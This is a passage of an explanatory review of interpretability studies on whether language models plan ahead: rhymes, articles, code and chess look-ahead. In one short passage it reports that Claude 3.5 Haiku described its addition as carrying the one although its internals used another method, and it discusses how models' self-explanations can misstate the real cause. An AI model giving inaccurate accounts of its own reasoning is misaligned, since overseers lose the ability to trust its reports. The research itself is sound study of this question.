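Haiku represented "habit" on the newline in the same run in which it later wrote "rabbit", so "habit" is an unchosen alternative that researchers can name and locate. When the researchers suppressed only the "rabbit" features, the probability of "habit" after "like a starving" rose from 19 to 95 per cent. When they also suppressed the "habit" features, "habit" dropped out of the most likely endings, none of which exceeded 7 per cent. The two tests differ only in the "habit" features, so these must have been supporting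 the word.

The two candidates also seem to be separately represented, because suppressing "rabbit" left the "habit" features at 98 per cent of their normal activity.

But Haiku ended the line with "rabbit" rather than "habit" only because it was picking the most likely token at each step. When the researchers sampled whole lines without any intervention, "habit" was the last word in 34 per cent of them and "rabbit" in 22 per cent. The state at the newline therefore did not fix the ending, and the words written afterwards did much to determine it. Once the line contained "like a starving", the odds favoured "rabbit" by about four to one, presumably because "starving" fits a rabbit better than a habit.

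The sampled lines also cast doubt on the idea that "habit" was the next choice after "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the share of lines ending in "habit" fell from 34 to 26 per cent, while the share ending in "it" rose from 34 to 44. The simplified graph contains no planned-word feature for "it", and suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" reduced its share only to 30 per cent. Haiku may have planned that ending through features the researchers did not identify, or may have improvised it.

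The researchers never suppressed "habit" alone, so their results don't establish whether its presence affected the line Haiku wrote, for instance by competing with "rabbit". They also don't describe any feature that marks one candidate as chosen and the other as rejected. The evidence shows that Haiku represented two possible endings at the same time and that each could influence the output, but it doesn't show a step at which Haiku compared them and rejected one.

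### What the graph leaves out

The graphs capture only part of what Haiku computes, and nobody can interpret the error nodes that represent the rest. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased selection of successes. *Circuit Tracing* reports one measure of the gap, but for an 18-layer research model, not Haiku. The largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases, on a test set that excluded the easiest predictions.

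Interventions on the real model make up for some of this. However, the researchers hold feature activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features below that layer agree with the graph by construction. They therefore give most weight to changes in the output, such as the new last words.

The method also has two limitations that matter for reading a plan later. It takes the attention pattern as given, so it can't explain why Haiku attended to the newline. Knowing why would help predict whether a later question about the poem would lead Haiku to attend there again. And a graph traced back from a later word can't include anything about the rhyme that Haiku computed in the top layer at the newline.

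Haiku's weights are not public, so researchers outside Anthropic have looked for similar planning in open models. Hanna and Ameisen used features, and Maar, Paperno and colleagues used steering in *What's the plan?* (2026).

### Using the plan and explaining it

If a user asks Haiku why it ended the line with "rabbit", the positions of the question and answer can attend to the newline's keys and values as long as these remain in the cache, just as the position of "starving" could. But the poetry experiments measured only the words of the poem, so they did not test whether Haiku uses the plan when it explains its choice.

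A model can use a state to write a line without using it to explain the line. Training rewards attention to the newline when it helps predict the rest of the line. To explain the rhyme, Haiku would have to retrieve the same information in a different context and turn it into a statement about its reasons. It could also work out a good explanation from the couplet alone, because "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and goes well with a carrot. In the same study, Haiku said it had done an addition by carrying the one, although its graph showed a different method.

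A direct test would keep the written couplet the same and change only the newline state. After Haiku had written "rabbit", researchers could inject "green" into that state and ask which other endings Haiku had considered. Nothing in the couplet suggests "green", so if Haiku named it, the answer would have to depend on the altered state. "Habit" would be a weaker test, because anyone looking for a rhyme could think of it. The researchers would also need to ask a control question unrelated to the poem, since the injected feature might make "green" more likely in any answer.

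## Planned rhymes in open models

Four studies published in 2026 looked for planned rhymes in open-weight models. Their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions, because the studies changed states at different positions and use the word "planning" for different things. Maar and colleagues, in *What's the plan?*, call planning a universal mechanism, present from 1 billion parameters upwards. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters seldom plan far ahead. Ma and Rui report that only one of 14 models uses the newline as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, and Jacopin finds no plan at the newline in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters.

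### A sound the model has already read

One of Ma and Rui's prompts contains the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright,". A suitable second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Here, "fright" is called the cue word and "night" the ending.

The hidden states at the cue word "fright" encode its sound because the model has just processed that word. Even a model that improvises its rhyme uses this sound, by attending back to "fright" when it reaches the end of its line. If researchers replaced the states at "fright" with those from "fear", both an improvising model and a planning model would end the line with a word like "appear". Such a test shows that the model gets its rhyme from the cue word, but it can't separate planning from improvisation because it amounts to editing the prompt.

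The newline is more informative because it has no sound of its own. If a state there controls how the second line ends, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position before it began the line. The model may have moved only the sound, without choosing a word.

Changing the cue word's states works in almost every open model. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhymes, they collected 85 first lines and averaged the hidden states at one position and layer. The steering vector from one rhyme to another was

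v = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the original rhyme).

Averaging cancels out much of what varies from line to line, such as the subject, and keeps what lines with the same rhyme have in common. The researchers added the vector at a single position and layer, whichever combination worked best for each model. In all but two models, steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines had the correct one. Those two were small base models that rhymed poorly even without steering. Steering at the cue word worked in all 23 models, usually in the lower layers.

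Ma and Rui used activation patching instead. They built five pairs of prompts that differed only in the cue word, using near-synonyms such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain" so that the sound changed but the meaning hardly did. When they replaced the states from "fright" with those from "fear", a model completed the second line as "and hoped that someone would appear". Patching the cue word worked in all three model families they tested, at about 3 billion parameters and above.

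Maar and colleagues count such effects as forward planning, which they define as creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later word. The stored sound of "fright" meets this definition because the later word "night" shares it. But an improvising model would store the same sound, so their claim that all these models plan depends on whether the words before the ending also adapt to the rhyme.

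### Whether the line leads up to its ending

To test this, Maar and colleagues asked whether a second line still leads a model to its rhyme without the first line. After a line ending in "brick", for example, a model might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They deleted the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete what remained. If the model had planned the line around the rhyme, it should now produce a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance. They estimated chance from how often words from the other rhyme families appeared.

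Every model beat chance on this test. Steered lines also pointed towards the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines pointed towards theirs. The steered lines often differed from the unsteered ones well before the last word. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

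Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3. They had Qwen3-32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics and asked smaller models to complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent when they also accepted words that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". The smallest models usually failed to rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen then steered the rhyme through transcoder features at the end of the first line. Qwen3 represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, instead of a single feature. They suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, and in up to 60 per cent with vowel-only rhymes. This is a substantial effect given how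 often these models normally rhyme. The features represent sounds at the end of a line that the model has already read, so this result is also compatible with improvisation, although Hanna and Ameisen call it forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original and the steered second line, then had the model finish each one while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had been written to suit the new rhyme, the model should have found a rhyming word more easily for that line. It did equally well with both. With the steering turned off, the model still ended nearly 60 per cent of the steered lines with the original rhyme.

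Steering the rhyme features changed the words in the middle of the line. In the two larger models, steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines that differed only through random sampling. But Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that the new words suited the new rhyme any better.

In their test of backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model could rely only on the words of the second. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place with its steered features. A model that can look back for the rhyme has less need of a helpful lead-up, so their test may miss small adaptations. Maar and colleagues' test may instead detect planning where there is none. Many words in "-ight" concern light and darkness, so a line that stays on that subject would tend to end in "-ight" even without a plan. Averaging over 85 lines would not remove a theme that most of them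 share.

In the test by Maar and colleagues, adaptations just before the ending also count. A model could write most of the line without regard to the rhyme, decide on "night" near the end, and add "in the" to lead up to it, which would make the deleted word easy to recover.

Hanna and Ameisen's attribution graphs support the idea that these models prepare rhymes late. In the larger Qwen3 models, features that signal the approaching end of a poetic line become active partway through the second line. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, and attention brings in the rhyme features from there. Amplifying the line-ending features early in the line made models rhyme more than two tokens early, and suppressing them reduced rhyming accuracy to below 20 per cent in all but the smallest model. One intervention produced "Beneath the gray lay stray", which contains three rhyming words.

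Maar and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, attend to the cue word and the newline throughout the second line, but influence the next word only at certain positions, mostly towards the end. At four such positions, the researchers replaced the two heads' outputs with those they would have had under steering. This reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the choice between the original and the new continuation. At one of these positions, the choice was between "every trick" and "sun and rain", so the rhyme affected words before the last one.

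A minority of the Qwen3 graphs contain features for a specific upcoming word. For example, a feature that promotes "night" can become active before the model writes "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether such features can shape the words leading up to their target outside poetry. They gave the models openings of simple children's stories, amplified the features to between three and seven times their usual activity, and checked whether the target word appeared, whether the text up to it made sense, and whether the preceding words had changed to fit it.

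Steering with the feature for "night" made a model write that a girl on a walk "saw a cat in the night" instead of seeing a cat and following it. With the feature for "dream", a character had "a recurring dream". Larger models succeeded more often, but even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three conditions in only about 10 per cent of cases. Stronger steering often made a model repeat the word or use it where it didn't fit. These results show that some features can produce a short lead-up to a word, but not how often the model uses them this way without steering.

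### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui used both probes and patching to look for the rhyme at the newline. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the ending each model would write, and compared probes on the newline with probes on the first token of the second line. If the model merely accumulated information as it read and wrote, the later token should have been at least as informative. In the largest model of each family, the newline probes predicted the ending clearly better. In Gemma 3, their advantage rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, the difference could have been due to chance.

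These probes may have detected only the cue word's sound, which the newline can contain just because the model attended to the previous word. Ma and Rui therefore used patching to test whether the newline controls the rhyme. The table shows the percentage of lines that took on the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the states at one position in every layer.

| Model | Cue word replaced | Newline replaced |
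|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

A rhyme could be decoded from the hidden state at the newline in Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, but these models did not depend on it, whereas Gemma 3 27B did. When Gemma's newline state was altered, the original cue word was still available to later positions, yet the model usually rhymed according to the altered state.

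Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that, in the lower layers, replacing the cue word's state changed the rhyme but replacing the newline's state did not. Around layer 30, the cue word's effect dropped sharply and the newline's rose, peaking at 63 per cent at layer 33 of 62. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff. The peak is well below the last layer, so later positions can read the state. The estimate of the peak is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78 per cent, and the individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent.

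Ma and Rui confirmed the pattern with steering vectors computed from many more prompts. Steering at the newline between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma-3-27B produced the target rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of lines, but steering at the newline had almost no effect in the two other large models. In separate controls, they inserted a vector of zeros or a state from a sentence about the weather at the cue word. Neither often produced the other rhyme, so the effect of patching depends on which word the state comes from, not on disruption to the model.

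They then looked for the parts of the network that carry the rhyme to the newline. Replacing the output of any single attention head had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by the strength of their attention from the newline to the cue word. The top three gave the cue word at least 95 per cent of their attention. Replacing those three together had almost no effect, but replacing the top five changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of lines.

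A stricter test isolated the path from the cue word through these heads to the newline. Ma and Rui ran the original prompt with only the cue word's state replaced and recorded each head's output at the newline. They then inserted only those outputs into a run of the unmodified prompt. Inserting the outputs of the five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of lines, which is 90 per cent of the 63 per cent peak. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did the MLPs at the newline. The 90 per cent figure is uncertain for the same reason as the peak. Adding more heads lowered the rate, which was 32 per cent with fifteen heads.

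*What's the plan?* provides independent evidence from 23 models. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. It worked slightly less well than steering at the cue word, but had a comparable effect on the words leading up to the ending. Ma and Rui found a handoff in only one model, but they did not test any Gemma 2 model, so the two results are compatible.

Maar and colleagues also compared features from sparse autoencoders in two models. One feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night" and again on the newline after a first line with that rhyme. It is not active on the newline after the second line, when the model no longer needs the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the newline that follows. These are only two features, but they match the steering results for the two models.

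Even in Gemma-3-27B, later positions can use either the newline or the cue word to rhyme. Maar and colleagues blocked later positions from attending to the cue word, the newline, or both. With both blocked, the model could no longer rhyme well. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and still led up to its endings, although the lead-up was best when both were available. Ma and Rui's patches show that the newline can determine the rhyme, but the blocking experiment shows that the model can rhyme without it. The handoff therefore means that the newline's state prevails when both are available, with the cue word as a backup.

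Ma and Rui leave open whether the model reads the newline state during normal writing or responds to it only when researchers have planted a different rhyme there. Maar and colleagues found a small loss when they blocked the newline, which suggests that the model normally makes some use of it.

The Gemma models also differ from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where researchers found features for the words "rabbit" and "habit". The state in the Gemma models seems to specify mainly a sound, which would leave later positions to choose among many endings. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night", which rhyme, they could change the probability of a given ending by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The stronger effect in the larger model may mean that word-level plans develop as models get larger, but it comes from one prompt and steering vectors built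 from only a handful of examples.

### Small models and the prolepsis paper

Jacopin tested four base models, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, using publicly available cross-layer transcoders. The main prompts were four-line poems that stopped before the final word. One ended with the lines "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and injected a feature for "around" at each position in turn.

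In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" left its probability below one in ten million at every position except the last, where it rose to 48 per cent. In Llama 3.2 1B, a different injected word reached 85 per cent, again only at the last position. Injection in these two models was therefore effective just before the line's final word, which the model was about to predict anyway, and not at the newline. In the Qwen3 models, the injected word never reached 1 per cent at any position.

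Random features also had their largest effect at the last position, although the effect was far smaller. Jacopin concludes that the location of the largest effect reflects where an intervention can most change the next word, and not necessarily where the model chooses a rhyme. These prompts also supply the whole line except its ending, so they leave the model nothing to plan.

In a second experiment, Jacopin therefore stopped the prompt at the newline and let the models write the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected "around" became the first word of 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". Slightly more lines than usual ended in the "around" rhyme (38 against 21), but the increase vanished once Jacopin discounted lines that repeated the injected word.

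Features may not represent every plan, so Jacopin also patched the newline in Gemma 2 2B without using them. Each pair of prompts differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. Replacing the newline's whole state at every layer with the state from the other prompt produced that prompt's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4 per cent.

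The model rhymed correctly in only 357 of the 1,260 unpatched lines, so even a complete transfer of control could not have changed the rhyme in most of them, but it should have changed far more than 11. The newline states in each pair differed slightly, so they contained some trace of the preceding word. Gemma 2 2B therefore resembles the small Gemma 3 models, in which the newline has no control over the rhyme.

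Jacopin's finding that injecting features at the cue word had no effect in Llama 3.2 1B is harder to reconcile with the other studies. Ma and Rui changed the rhyme in 59 per cent of lines by patching the cue word in a Llama model of the same size. The difference is probably due to how Jacopin found the features. Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from a word that Haiku wrote, whereas Jacopin searched for features whose output promotes particular words. That search favours features that make a model say a word next. Adding such a feature at the cue word may not change the information about its sound that later positions read there, whereas patching replaces the whole state, including that information.

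These experiments also changed the interpretation of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), which had presented the steering results for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as a replication of the planning site in Haiku. The paper uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a model commits to a decision in its early layers, attention heads maintain it, and no later layer corrects it.

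The second version, from July 2026, acknowledges that its "planning site" was the last token of the prompt, next to the ending, and renames it the "commitment site". It still claims that steering works at a single position, but no longer claims that this is the same position as in Haiku. It also withdraws a report that rhyme features were naturally active there. The software had read the transcoder's input from the wrong point in the network, and the features' true activity was zero.

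The correction also weakens the broader claim that planning is visible only through cross-layer transcoders. The first version based this claim on the failure of six other methods to redirect the rhyme. The revision limits it to the six methods as tested and cites *What's the plan?*. One of the six used averaged steering vectors much like those of Maar and colleagues. But Jacopin added them next to the ending rather than at the cue word, and counted only cases where one particular word became the model's top choice. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether such vectors can change a rhyme.

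The other claim, that commitment requires more than 16 layers, rested on a comparison of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, with Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16. The two models also differ in training data and tokenizer. The revised paper calls the claim a hypothesis. Its evidence that a decision persists through the layers still holds for the cases tested, but the decision persists within the computation of one word, which doesn't show that the model chose the word before starting the line.

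### Possible reasons for the differences

The disagreement is partly about what "planning" means. If it only requires storing a sound that will matter later, nearly all the models plan. If the rhyme must also influence earlier words in the line, Maar and colleagues have evidence for every model they tested, though some of it may reflect shared themes or the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen ask whether the earlier words suit the rhyme better, and in Qwen3 they mostly found that they don't. Ma and Rui's requirement is about where the plan is located. Their patching prompts already included the first words of the second line, and they scored only the line's rhyme. Their results for Llama and Qwen3 therefore rule out control from the newline, but not a plan that the model forms later in the line.

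Replacing all layers at any one of several positions after the newline never changed the rhyme. This is evidence against a plan stored at just one of these positions, but the plan could still be spread over several, or the model could recompute it from the cue word as it goes along.

Differences in how researchers find features can explain why Jacopin's steering failed at the cue word, but not why patching the newline has no effect in most open models. Ma and Rui's patching doesn't depend on features, and it had no effect at the newline in 13 of 14 models. Jacopin's patching gave the same result for Gemma 2 2B.

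Gemma 3 has no measurable handoff at 1, 4 or 12 billion parameters but a strong one at 27 billion, which fits Jacopin's negative results in small models. But size alone is not enough, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama has no handoff. A large size may not be necessary either, since steering at the newline works in Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't be included in this size comparison because Anthropic has not published its parameter count.

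Something about Gemma's architecture or training may therefore contribute. The tokenizer does not seem to explain the difference. When a line ends in a comma, Gemma gives the newline its own token, while Qwen3 and Llama merge it with the comma. But Gemma 3 12B uses the same tokenizer as Gemma 3 27B and shows no handoff. The example couplets in *What's the plan?* also have no comma at the end of the first line, and steering at the newline still had little effect in Llama and Qwen3. Training as a chat assistant is not the cause either, because the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also respond to newline steering.

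The remaining possible explanations are differences in pretraining data and network details, which none of the four studies varied independently of size. Ma and Rui write that what sets Gemma-3-27B apart is unresolved. Comparing models of different sizes that share the same design and training text would separate the effect of scale from that of the model family.

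## Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

English speakers write "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, so the right article depends on the word after it. A model that reliably writes "an" when a sentence calls for "accountant" needs some information about that word before it writes the article. Articles are therefore easier to study than the middle of a line of verse, where researchers disagree about whether the words suit the coming rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen used articles to trace an output token back to a cause inside the model.

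### The task and the two conditions

Qwen3 models received prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", preceded by one completed example about a biologist. The dataset contains 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an".

Their definition of planning sets two conditions for a representation of the noun. It must cause the model to write the noun at least two tokens later (forward planning). It must also cause the model to write a context that licenses the noun, meaning words that the noun can properly follow (backward planning).

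"An" can come right before "accountant" but not "biologist". By contrast, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning only, because the next word is "is" whatever the capital is.

A representation can meet the definition even if it also helps predict the next token. A representation of "accountant" immediately helps predict "an", so ordinary next-token training rewards it. The representation is therefore not pre-caching as Wu and colleagues define the term, and it fits their breadcrumbs hypothesis well.

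Hanna and Ameisen measured recall, the share of prompts calling for a given article on which the model chose that article. Every model had a recall above 80 per cent for "a". For "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had zero recall because they always chose "a". Recall rose with size through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and exceeded 80 per cent at 14 billion. When the researchers supplied the correct article, the models generally produced the intended noun more than 60 per cent of the time, so ignorance of the noun was not the main cause of the failures. The small models could often find the noun when they had to write it, but did not use it one token earlier to choose the article.

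### From "accountant" to "an"

In the attribution graph for Qwen3-14B, features for "accountant" are active at the position of "is". They activate features that promote "accountant" or its first letters. Those features then activate "say an" features, which raise the probability of "an". Like the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "accountant" features seem to represent the word whether or not it is planned.

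Hanna and Ameisen then set planning features to zero on prompts where a model had chosen the right article. They selected features that were active at "is" and either promoted the planned word or responded to it in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most. Setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an" where "an" was correct, but had almost no effect where "a" was correct.

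On prompts where a model had chosen the wrong article, raising the planning features to five times their usual activity greatly increased the probability of "an" where it was correct, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These mid-sized models therefore seem to have the same mechanism but do not always activate it strongly enough. When the models failed on "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded.

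As a control, the researchers changed an equal number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same position. Setting these to zero occasionally lowered performance, but multiplying them did not improve it.

A second control tested whether the "say an" features were needed. An "accountant" feature might point partly towards "an" in the model's output. Combined with a general boost to both articles, this would be enough to select "an" without any intermediate step. The researchers therefore repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and amplifying the planning features lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Much of the effect therefore passes through the intermediate features.

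In these interventions, the researchers measured only the effect on the article. In a separate test, they amplified the same features while models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word, which is evidence that the features also produce the noun. They seldom wrote "a" or "an" before it, which suggests that the features promote an article only where the sentence calls for one.

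### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

Hanna and Ameisen use a task about verbs to answer the objection that a model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that writing "an" is just the first step of writing "accountant". The phrase "is 1 dog" is much less plausible as a single unit. They also tested Spanish articles, where the noun's grammatical gender determines the choice.

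| Choice | Example | Recall of the less common form | Effect of changing the planning features |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is **an** accountant | zero up to 1.7B, above 80% at 14B | strong for "an", almost none for "a" |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there **is** 1 | poor up to 4B, perfect from 8B | strong for "is", almost none for "are" |
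| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es **el** pulpo | rises with size, but never above 60% for "la" | little |

In the verb task, features for the number 1 activate features that promote "is". Small models could do the arithmetic but failed to choose the right verb. When given the wrong verb, they still produced the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters often changed the number to fit the verb instead, so a written token can override the answer these models would otherwise have given.

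The Spanish result is weaker mainly because the researchers found few planning features for these nouns. The features they found often responded to the English word, such as "octopus", which has no grammatical gender. The transcoders may have missed the relevant features, so the Spanish task doesn't show whether the models choose the article based on a planned noun.

Results were better in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much like "loaves" in "two loaves of bread". The noun determines which measure word is used. In ten sentences, the researchers suppressed the features for the planned noun and amplified those for a noun from another sentence. The smallest model then produced the other noun's measure word in 20 per cent of cases, and the largest did so in 52 per cent. About half of the effect remained when the researchers froze other features, perhaps because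 some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning without deciding in advance which word a model might plan or how far ahead. They used sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and two criteria:

- Future-token encoding: the logit lens, applied to the feature's direction, ranks a later token of the output among its top tokens.
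- Precursor influence: subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later one, and removes the later token from the output.

A feature that meets both conditions counts as planning. If it encodes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token, it counts as improvisation. The researchers did not classify cases where the later token already appeared in the prompt or the intervention produced nonsense.

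On the "grab it" couplet, Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no features met both criteria. Features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last word, so the model improvised the rhyme, whereas Haiku had prepared a rhyme at the newline. Jacopin also found no plan at the newline in Gemma 2 2B.

The researchers could classify 24 of 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, and it began its code with "digits.sort()". A feature promoting "sort" was active before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with "max_num", never sorted the list and failed the task.

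The base model, which had not been through instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, it had features for "2", which belongs to the correct formula, and for a minus sign, which led to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign features made the model write the correct formula, so "2" was an unchosen alternative that it could still use.

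These criteria are easier to meet than those in the article experiments. Nainani and colleagues let the model rewrite everything after the intervention, so the later token may disappear only because the next token changed and the rest of the code changed with it. They also trace the planned "2" back to a first-layer feature on the word "find", in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". Because attention is causal, the state at "find" can't depend on the later word "tetrahedral" or contain a plan for this particular formula, yet the feature passed both tests. The figure of 13 planned tasks may therefore be too high.

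### The layers of the noun and of the article

A later position could read the cause of "an" only if that cause is below the top layer. Hanna and Ameisen describe the order of the circuit's steps but don't give layer numbers. The "accountant" features that work through "say an" features must be in a lower layer than those features, and so below the top layer, which means later positions can read the states that contain them. The "say an" features act directly on the output, so some of them could be in the top layer, where no later position can read them.

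*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives layer numbers for other models. Kim and Lee first found a direction in the models' token vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest. They fitted it only on words whose spelling matches their sound, but it also correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", across three small models.

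They then adapted the linear probes of Pal and colleagues to predict the upcoming noun from the state just before the article. In late layers, the noun was among the probe's top five predictions about 90 per cent of the time. To test whether the noun's sound controls the article, they set the sound component of that state to its average value for the other article. This switched the article in 84 to 90 per cent of cases at the best layer. They had kept only passages where the model predicted both the article and the next word correctly, which may explain why the mechanism looks so reliable in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

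In Llama-3.3-70B, the same change worked only in the last few layers, switching the article in 86 per cent of cases at layer 78 of 80. A probe could already read the noun at earlier layers. By the reading rule, a later position can read the state at layer 78 only in its own layers 79 and 80. It therefore has more layers in which to use the noun than to use the step that turned the noun into a choice of article.

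*What's the plan?* provides evidence that later positions read information about a coming noun. Maar and colleagues asked models questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and steered one state near the end of the question towards the other answer. In all 23 models, this changed how often the model wrote each noun and each article. The steering worked best in a middle layer, though the search covered only the middle 80 per cent of layers. The model writes the article several tokens after the steered position, so the steering must have affected the article through attention.

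Steering changed how often even the smallest of these models chose "a" or "an", whereas the small Qwen3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's experiment always chose "a". But Maar and colleagues began each prompt with one example of each article, and they measured the change in frequency, not whether the models reliably chose the correct article. Their steering vectors also came from questions about different things, so the vectors may have changed what the question seemed to be about rather than a planned answer.

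A smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B separated the effect of the hidden state from that of the written word. The model read "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and continued an answer that began "Now there". When the researchers steered the state at the question mark, the model wrote "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When they supplied "is" without steering, it never wrote "1", so the verb alone could not explain the changed answer. The effect was unusually strong for this question. Across the test questions, steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 only 9 per cent of the time and never from 1 to 3.

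### "Why did you write 'an'?"

Suppose Qwen3-14B has written "an accountant" and a user asks why it wrote "an". We can compare the model's answer with the experiments, in which a representation of "accountant" at the position of "is" activated features that promote "an". The word "accountant" was not yet in the text when the model chose "an", so only the hidden states contained the reason at that point.

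By the time the user asks why the model chose "an", the word "accountant" is already in the text. The model can read the cached keys and values at "is", or it can read "accountant" and apply the grammar rule. Either way it would reply that "accountant" begins with a vowel sound, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model read the earlier state.

Citing the grammar rule can also misstate the cause. If the 1.7-billion-parameter model writes "a biologist", it could correctly explain that "biologist" begins with a consonant, but it chose "a" on every prompt, whatever the noun. Even in the larger models, removing the planning features hardly affected "a", which suggests that they write it largely by default. This kind of explanation would therefore be roughly true of "an" but mostly false of "a", and a reader couldn't tell the two cases apart from the text.

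The model may also use different information to explain the article than to choose it. Kim and Lee made up new tokens and varied only how strongly their vectors pointed in the vowel-sound direction. This changed which article the three small models wrote before the token, but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on their answers when asked whether the word began with a vowel sound. So a model could state the rule correctly without using the representation that had selected "an".

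None of these studies asked a model to explain its choice of article. A useful test would use a sentence in which the planned noun and the written noun differ. For example, the model might choose "an" because of "accountant" and then, through random sampling, write "auditor". Asked to explain the "an", the model would name "auditor" if it relied on the text, but could name "accountant" if it relied on the state at "is". The model could still guess "accountant" from the description of the job, so researchers would have to check whether it names that word less often when they remove the planning features at "is" and leave the text unchanged.

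## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

In chess, the reason for a move is often a later move, such as a checkmate that a sacrifice makes possible. Researchers can use a chess engine to find the best later moves, so they know what to look for inside a network. Look-ahead is therefore easier to test for in chess than in rhyming verse, where many endings are acceptable.

### The network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search. The search tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting boards. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network receives one board and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass. A bot that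 used a slightly smaller Leela network, also without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each of the board's 64 squares is one position, and the network computes a hidden state for every square at every layer. A move's score depends only on the final hidden states of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chessformer* that this design lets researchers attribute internal activity directly to squares. The studies described here number the layers from 0 to 14.

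The network learned from the results of searches by an earlier Leela network, so training rewarded it for reproducing in one pass what a search finds by trying many sequences of moves. The Leela project has since released larger networks, including one with 191 million parameters, but *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that the interpretability results come from this smaller one.

### Puzzles that need look-ahead

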